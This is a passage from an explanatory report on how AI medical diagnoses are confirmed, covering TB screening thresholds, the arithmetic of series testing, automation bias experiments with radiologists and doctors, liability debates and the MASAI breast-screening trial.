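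Practices with the AI stethoscope did not diagnose more heart failure than the others. Their rate was 0.94 times that of the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so any increase across the whole group was probably no more than 2 per cent. After 12 months, 70 per cent of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it only infrequently. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40 per cent had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34 per cent of all the recordings. According to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researchers blamed the drop in use on the extra steps and poor integration with patients' electronic records.

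Early news coverage was more favourable, reporting that patients examined with the device were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. That figure compares patients who had the AI examination with apparently similar patients at the control practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley objects that this is no longer randomised evidence, because it depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. Doctors chose when to use the device, so they may have used it on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

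An earlier trial got better results by giving doctors less to do. Software looked for signs of a weak heart in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It put its result in the ordinary report, with an alert that recommended an echocardiogram. Across 22,641 patients, doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1 per cent of the AI group and 1.6 per cent of the control group, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. Doctors in the AI group did not order significantly more echocardiograms, which suggests that they were better at choosing which patients to scan.

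### The arithmetic of two tests

Testing in series means giving the second test only to people who were positive on the first, and counting as ill only those who are positive on both. Call the sensitivities of the two tests Se1 and Se2, and their specificities Sp1 and Sp2. An ill person gets a diagnosis only if both tests are positive. A healthy person gets a wrong diagnosis only if both tests err. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

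Sensitivity of the pair = Se1 × Se2

Specificity of the pair = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

If a diagnosis requires a positive result from both the AI and a further test, the combination always misses at least as many ill people as the AI alone, but it usually raises far fewer false alarms.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, like the program in the earlier cancer example, so it flags 90 of the ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Those flagged then take a confirmatory test with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. On average, it is positive for 76.5 of the 90 ill people and 9.9 of the 990 healthy ones, so about 89 per cent of those who test positive are ill.

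| Group | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the AI | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Confirmed, if errors are independent | 76.5 | 9.9 | 89% |
| Confirmed, if the test wrongly confirms 20% of the AI's false alarms | 76.5 | 198 | 28% |

The formulas give the same result. The combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, and the combined specificity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.01, or 99.9 per cent. The clinic misses 23.5 ill people on average. The confirmatory test wrongly clears 13.5 of them, and the AI does not flag the other 10, so they never take the test.

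### Why the errors must be independent

The table's last row shows what happens when both tests make the same mistakes. If the confirmatory test wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the AI's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 198 healthy people receive a diagnosis and only 28 per cent of the confirmed cases are real. This could happen even with a published specificity of 99 per cent, if the researchers measured it in people with clear lungs and the clinic tests people whose lungs looked suspicious to the AI. To estimate how many false alarms the test will confirm, the clinic needs its specificity among healthy people whom the AI has flagged.

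Even a specificity of 99 per cent in the clinic's own population would not guarantee a good result. The test would be wrong about 99 of the 9,900 healthy people, and in the worst case all 99 would be among the 990 whom the AI had wrongly flagged. The share of real cases would then fall to 44 per cent.

Tests share errors when they respond to the same misleading feature. A healed TB infection can leave a scar that the software flags, and may also leave traces of bacterial DNA that a molecular test picks up. In Uganda, 81 of the 382 positive results were "trace", the faintest grade, and Sung and colleagues repeated their analysis with these counted as negative. A second program trained on similar X-rays would probably share more of the first program's errors than a sputum test does, and a second person reading the same image might too.

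The second test can also repeat the AI's error if the person performing it knows the AI's result. The Ugandan laboratory worked without the X-ray scores, and seeing them would not have changed its machine's result. An echocardiogram or an eye examination depends more on the person performing it. A specialist might call a borderline valve diseased after reading on the referral that the AI had flagged it. A clinic can reduce this risk by leaving the AI's output off the referral, though the specialist will still guess that something prompted it.

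Shared errors among ill people have a different effect. Early disease may produce both a faint shadow and few bacteria, so both tests miss the same patients. Suppose the confirmatory test would miss 15 ill people, including the 10 whom the AI missed. The test then confirms 85 of the 90 ill people whom the AI flagged, more than the formula predicts. But it would not find the other 10 even if everyone took it, and a clinic that relied on it to check the AI's negatives would wrongly conclude that the AI had missed nobody.

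### The people nobody tests

A clinic that tests only the people the AI flags cannot measure the AI's sensitivity, because it never learns how many ill people the AI cleared. In Uganda 43,886 people, or 83 per cent, scored below 0.1, and nobody asked them for sputum. Sung and colleagues had to assume what share of them would have tested positive. At a share of 0.1 per cent, which they supported with data from another Ugandan study that tested everyone, the software's sensitivity at that threshold was 89.9 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, the estimated national prevalence, it was 74.5 per cent. The two assumptions differ by fewer than 100 people among the nearly 44,000 who were not tested.

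The remedy is to test a random sample of the people whom the AI clears, which takes a large sample and a very accurate test. In the worked example, the AI clears 8,920 people, 10 of whom are ill. If the clinic gave 1,000 of them the confirmatory test, it would find about one ill person and wrongly diagnose about ten healthy ones. It would have to repeat the positive tests or use a better method before it could draw any conclusion about the AI. Sampling people just below the threshold is more productive. Uganda's programme began with a threshold of 0.5, which the manufacturer recommends, and later lowered it to 0.1. On the more favourable assumption about the untested group, a threshold of 0.5 would have caught only 79.1 per cent of cases.

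In a high-risk group it may be worth testing everyone. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African study of people who lived with TB patients. Testing everyone's sputum found TB in 18 people without symptoms whom doctors would have missed by investigating only those with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. This increased diagnoses by more than half.

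### What confirmation costs

Lowering the threshold finds more cases but requires more tests for each one. In Uganda, laboratories ran about four sputum tests for every positive result among people who scored 0.9 or more, and about 127 among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A country with few test cartridges may reasonably decide not to test people with such low scores. False alarms also cause patients worry and lost working days, as must have happened with TRICORDER, where two-thirds of the heart failure flags were false alarms.

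A negative confirmatory test can do harm if doctors trust it too much. In a Chinese study that Wang and colleagues cite, Xpert was positive in 63.7 per cent of TB patients with symptoms but in only 40.6 per cent of those without. At the lower sensitivity, the confirmatory test in the worked example would identify about 37 of the clinic's 100 ill people instead of 76.5. Culture finds cases that other tests miss, but among pregnant women with HIV in Soweto, the median wait for a positive result was 17 days. In studies from Tanzania and Cape Town, delayed confirmation led doctors to classify some patients as having a dormant infection and to give them isoniazid alone, which is not enough to treat active disease.

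### Who controls the decision

When a sputum test settles the diagnosis, the clinician who signs the prescription has little left to decide. Much of the control lies with whoever chose the threshold and the test. *Beyond overall accuracy* notes that WHO sets no universal threshold. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* leaves the choice to the programme, which must weigh missed cases against its testing capacity. The Ugandan researchers lowered their threshold partly because they had spare capacity.

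A single threshold for everyone can also hide a choice about who gets tested. In Uganda, a man with a score of about 0.52 was as likely to have TB as a woman with a score of about 0.81, so one threshold for both sexes sends women for testing at a lower risk than men. Setting thresholds by age and sex raised the estimated sensitivity from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent without extra false alarms. The gain is small, but someone other than a nurse in a screening tent has to decide whether to use separate thresholds.

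For people above the threshold, a human is still in the loop, since somebody must act before treatment starts. For people below it, the software's result takes effect without anyone looking at their X-rays, so the human is out of the loop. If the screening programme regularly tested a sample of these people and changed the threshold when it found too many cases, a human would at least be on the loop.

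Clinicians keep some power in both groups. They can order a test for a patient with a low score and a bad cough, or repeat a negative test that doesn't fit the patient's condition. They can also treat without bacteriological proof. TRICORDER's doctors could decide whether to use the device at all, and many stopped using it.

Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, the person who sets the threshold should understand which patients it will miss and accept responsibility for missing them. Contracts sometimes place responsibility elsewhere. IDx-DR's manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. This gives an injured patient someone to claim against, but it does not help a patient who cannot get an appointment after the program correctly refers them.

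On balance, a good confirmatory test corrects false alarms better than a clinician's signature does, even though it leaves the clinician less to decide. It also gives the doctor a better reason to offer the patient for treatment, because bacteria in the sputum are more direct evidence of TB than an AI score of 0.9. But the procedure protects only the people the AI flags. Finding the cases it misses requires someone with the authority and budget to check its negative results.

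### When no test can answer in time

Some recommendations have no confirmatory test. If a program estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent risk of dying within a year, no scan can show whether the figure is right. The patient's outcome can't show this either, since someone with a 30 per cent risk may live or die. Researchers can check such predictions only across many patients, and even then treatment may have prevented some of the predicted deaths. A recommendation to choose one drug over another can't be confirmed for a single patient either, because nobody can see how the patient would have done on the other drug.

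In other cases a test exists but takes too long. When software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a blood culture may need a day or more to grow, and doctors often cannot wait that long to give antibiotics. They have to decide on the first dose from the warning and their own examination of the patient, and can stop or change the drug when the culture result arrives.

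## Confirming an AI diagnosis by clinical judgement

When no further test can settle a diagnosis in time, a clinician's judgement has to serve as the check. The clinician reviews both the case and the program's advice, then accepts, edits or rejects the advice. *Clinician in the loop*, a critical article in the BMJ by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), reports that the FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend this kind of review.

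*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how confirming an AI diagnosis works at a large American hospital system. A program examines every CT scan that doctors order for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. Either way, the radiologist has the full scan, which contains hundreds of images, and signs the report. A chatbot usually gives a written diagnosis with reasons, so a doctor can also accept part of its advice, for example by agreeing with the diagnosis but ordering a different test.

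Unlike a sputum test, a clinician's review of an AI diagnosis is influenced by the diagnosis itself. A radiologist who has seen the AI's heat map cannot ignore it, and it affects where they look first and how they interpret an ambiguous shadow.

Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 healthy people, and a radiologist reading those scans without the program would wrongly call 10 of them positive. If the flags don't influence the radiologist, 10 false alarms will remain after the review. If seeing a flag makes the radiologist call 40 of them positive, 40 will remain, even though the scans and the radiologist's skill are the same. A hospital therefore cannot use the radiologist's unassisted performance to predict how well the review will work.

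### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

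| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was misleading, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. But no patient's care depended on their answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use. The effect in an ordinary clinic could therefore be quite different in size, though not necessarily smaller, because radiologists who see an error only once in a hundred scans have less reason to stay on guard.

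Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study cannot show that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

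A program can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez reports a 2026 eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent when they read alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this experiment too shows that readers can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

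In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

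Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the main result was a difference of 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint) after adjustment with a statistical model. The model allows for other differences in the data, which can matter with only 22 doctors in each group. Doctors got the single most likely diagnosis right 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

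These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because they cover all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Some doctors also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT.

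All the doctors in the trial had been trained, so it does not show that the course was useless. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the results also don't show whether partly wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial had measured the ordinary harm of wrong information rather than automation bias. A doctor misled by a misprinted symptom in a textbook would also score lower. The trial cannot rule out this explanation, because no group received the same errors from a human source. *Do as AI say*, an experiment from 2021, made that comparison by giving doctors identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, wrong advice lowered their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. The experiment supports the reply, although it used only eight cases and most of the doctors were fairly inexperienced.

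If the reply is right, the problem has a different cause but is no smaller, since a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor got it from a chatbot or a colleague. But the cause affects the remedy. If doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice from any source, teaching them how chatbots fail may do little, and giving them evidence that does not come from the adviser may help more.

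### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

A doctor who cannot see that a program's advice is wrong in one case might still notice over many cases, if patients' outcomes keep differing from the program's predictions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

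In each experiment, the drug had the same effect in both groups, so the labels were irrelevant to how well it worked. It worked moderately well in the first experiment and not at all in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
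| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors estimated the drug's effect on the "less sensitive" patients almost exactly but overestimated it in the others. They still withheld the drug from an average of 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Since the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, six or seven of those 13 stayed ill who would have recovered with it.

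The second experiment shows why the doctors did not learn from experience that the label was wrong. On average they treated 23 or 24 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, which looks like success. Patients recovered just as often without the drug, but because the doctors followed the label, they had only six or seven untreated patients from whom they could learn this.

In practice, doctors know much more about their patients than a label and an outcome, and Vinas and colleagues caution that their task may be too artificial to generalise from. They also did not tell the doctors whether anyone had validated the AI, so trusting it may have been a reasonable starting point. In other ways the task was easier than hospital practice, where a doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, or never find out.

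### When doctors reject good advice

Doctors can also go wrong by giving correct advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had assessed the same patients, as the correct answer.

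The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not significantly improve their assessments on average. Their estimates did move about 18 per cent closer to the AI's predictions. Their assessments improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure also did better with the AI, but those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there did worse often enough to cancel the gains.

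To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They express beliefs as odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Their model is, in simplified form:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the disease as to patients without it. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own (b and d both equal 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI less weight than their own reading (b was smaller than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although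 both had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is eight times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, but mostly because the AI has reacted to the same shadow. Since the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, the prediction should only double the odds, to 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by eight and arrives at 67 per cent. One who makes that mistake and also gives the AI half its proper weight (b = ½) arrives at 41 per cent. The two mistakes partly cancel here, but in other cases the radiologist would have done better without the AI.

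The same radiologist can underuse an AI, as these did, and also be misled by it, as those in the mammogram experiment were. A radiologist who shifts their judgement a little towards the AI's in every case picks up some of its errors and misses much of the benefit of its correct answers. The settings also differed. The mammogram readers saw a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities.

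Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did reduce the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases are best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

An earlier chatbot trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave a similar result. It randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through complex written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

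Sánchez also offers a hypothesis for why a model can be much better than its users and still add little to their scores. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a doctor who could not have solved the case alone will also struggle to tell whether the chatbot has solved it.

Both results fit the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Some newer trials are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the chatbot is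 part of a joint procedure. Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed such a procedure and tested it with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI first assessed the case separately, and the AI then synthesised the two assessments.

The models have improved as well. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 study in *Science*. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can now outperform doctors who have access to the same AI. Such tests leave out much of medicine, including the bedside examination, but on the tasks they do cover, each override becomes more likely to be a mistake as the models improve.

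### What reviewers do in daily practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied how 389 radiologists reviewed the lung-clot program's results outside the laboratory, across 117,063 scans. The radiologists agreed with the program 97 per cent of the time when it found no clot and 84 per cent of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30 per cent of its flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second.

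The fall may have happened because the radiologists learned from experience that the program was usually right, or because they stopped examining the scans as carefully. The agreement figures would be the same in either case. Patients' death rates stayed roughly unchanged after the program was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but errors in a small share of reports might barely affect the death rate among everyone scanned.

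Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the program's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were similar, they cannot all have been using the program well. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the flags. Those who inspected very few and those who inspected nearly half both agreed with 81 per cent. A hospital that saw only the 81 per cent could not tell a radiologist who examined the alerts critically from one who rarely inspected them.

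Another trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the notes apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This counts against the idea that doctors in that setting automatically accepted the chatbot's advice, although the result would have been the same if they had ignored it.

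Long use of a program may also weaken the judgement meant to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. If using AI did lower their detection rate, a reviewer's skill before a program is introduced is a poor guide to how well they will catch its errors later.

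### What an override costs the doctor

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI was right, overriding it delays the patient's cancer diagnosis, and the doctor may be liable.

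A doctor may follow the AI even while believing that it is wrong, because the doctor faces many of the consequences of a mistaken override, while those of an unnecessary biopsy fall mostly on the patient. This can happen without automation bias, and better training in how the software fails would not prevent it.

Doctors have little legal certainty whether they follow an AI recommendation or reject it. Malpractice law generally defines negligence as a departure from customary care, and using AI is not yet customary. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol.

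Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. Requiring this for both choices would remove one advantage of agreeing, but it would take time. The radiologists in the lung-clot study agreed with nearly all of the program's negative results, and if they had to write a reason for each, they would soon be repeating a stock phrase. A hospital might do better to ask for reasons only on positive findings and a random sample of the rest.

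Contracts can leave doctors with more of the blame. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The clause formally put a human in the loop, whether or not the doctor could have known about the tool's errors.

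In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants manufacturers and vendors to be responsible, along with hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Earlier in the year it had called for rules requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

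So doctors would lead the use of AI but answer for less of the harm it causes. This is fair when a hospital imposes a tool and the doctor cannot check what went into it, as in the AMA's example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The reduced liability is harder to defend when the doctor could have checked and did not. Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell the doctor to review every output, a doctor who signs without looking has not used the product as intended and should not get the protection.

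The shield could also discourage doctors from overriding the software, unless the law protected reasonable overrides too. As Bettelheim describes it, the shield covers harm from AI products. A doctor who followed bad advice might therefore be protected, while one who rejected good advice could still face an ordinary malpractice claim.

### Whether doctors should be the safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This arrangement assumes that doctors who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch errors in complex software. The experiments above give good reason to doubt that they can, even with training.

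The law professor Nicholson Price makes a related argument in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). Price finds that regulators and hospitals do some of the work of governing medical AI but leave much of it to individual doctors, who are poorly prepared for it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises one of Price's examples, a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this.

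A program for predicting sepsis illustrates the same difficulty. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false, as Sánchez reports. Doctors on the wards could notice that many alerts were wrong, but could not easily notice the missed cases, because when a patient developed sepsis, nothing on the screen showed that the program had failed to give an alert.

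In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give doctors narrow, clearly defined duties in checking AI, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test medical AI as a tool that can work with little supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its output once it is in use. This approach would help places with few doctors, where requiring a specialist to review everything can leave patients with no diagnosis. It would also give the job of finding errors to people who see enough cases to find them. But small hospitals often lack the staff for such audits, so somebody else would have to pay for them.

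*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the views of Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who worked on Goh's trial. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, but argue that clinicians still have a role in deciding how to treat the patient. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that has no single correct answer. Patients often differ from those in the trials behind a guideline in their other illnesses, their circumstances or what they want. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," Parsons and Rodman write, and someone must be accountable for that decision.

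One argument for having a doctor confirm an AI diagnosis is that a doctor who will have to answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that has nothing at stake. This argument applies only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome, so a signature alone would not be enough.

Price and the BMJ authors doubt that doctors can correct the software's errors, while Parsons and Rodman want doctors to choose the treatment and take responsibility for it. A hospital could act on both positions by relying on audits to find errors in the software's diagnoses and leaving doctors to decide with each patient what to do about the diagnosis.

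That division would not make doctors independent of the AI. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors were making treatment decisions, and a meaningless label still changed whom they treated. A diagnosis also tends to narrow the choice of treatment before the doctor talks with the patient. A broad liability shield would reduce the doctor's stake in the result, which Parsons and Rodman consider essential, though a doctor who knows the patient has other reasons to care.

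Still, the evidence favours using doctors for what they know that the program does not. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the patient's history improved radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average. A biopsy can usually show whether the thyroid nodule is cancer. Whether a frail patient of 85 should have one depends on what treatment they would be willing to go through if it were cancer, which the doctor can ask them.

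## Second readers, selective review and AI that acts alone

Reviewing every AI result takes a lot of doctors' time, even though most results are right. A hospital can instead choose which cases people review and how many people review each one. It might assign two readers to difficult scans and one to the rest, have people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, or review a case only after a patient complains. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where many programmes already had two people read each scan before AI was introduced.

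### Two readers and a conference

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Other programmes use arbitration, in which another radiologist settles disagreements.

Double reading sends a scan to the conference if either reader finds it suspicious, whereas diagnosis with a confirmatory test requires two positive results. This catches cancers that a single reader would miss, and the conference dismisses many false alarms. Still, the German programme detected only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation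 of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

AI can enter this procedure in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who reads the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a reader | Gives one of the two independent opinions | One radiologist, and others if the case goes to conference |
| Third reader | Sends a high-scoring scan to the conference even if both radiologists passed it | Two radiologists |
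| Sorting by risk | Decides whether a scan needs one reader or two | One or two radiologists |
| Safety net | Alerts a radiologist who has just cleared a suspicious scan | Two radiologists, one of whom looks again |

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, tested the first arrangement by having two radiologists and an AI assess the same women's scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Even the scans that only the AI had flagged went to a conference of radiologists, so people still decided whom to recall.

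### MASAI: one reader for most scans

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, tested using AI to sort scans by risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

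| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a good measure of safety because they include the cancers that readers missed. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

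The trial did not establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

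The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell how many belong to each group.

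The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a programme like Sweden's can safely drop the second reader for most scans if it uses AI as the trial did. It does not show that the programme could drop the first reader, because a radiologist read every scan. It also does not show how much control that radiologist had, because the results could have been the same if the readers had simply followed the software's marks and the marks were good.

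### PRAIM: a tag before reading and an alert after it

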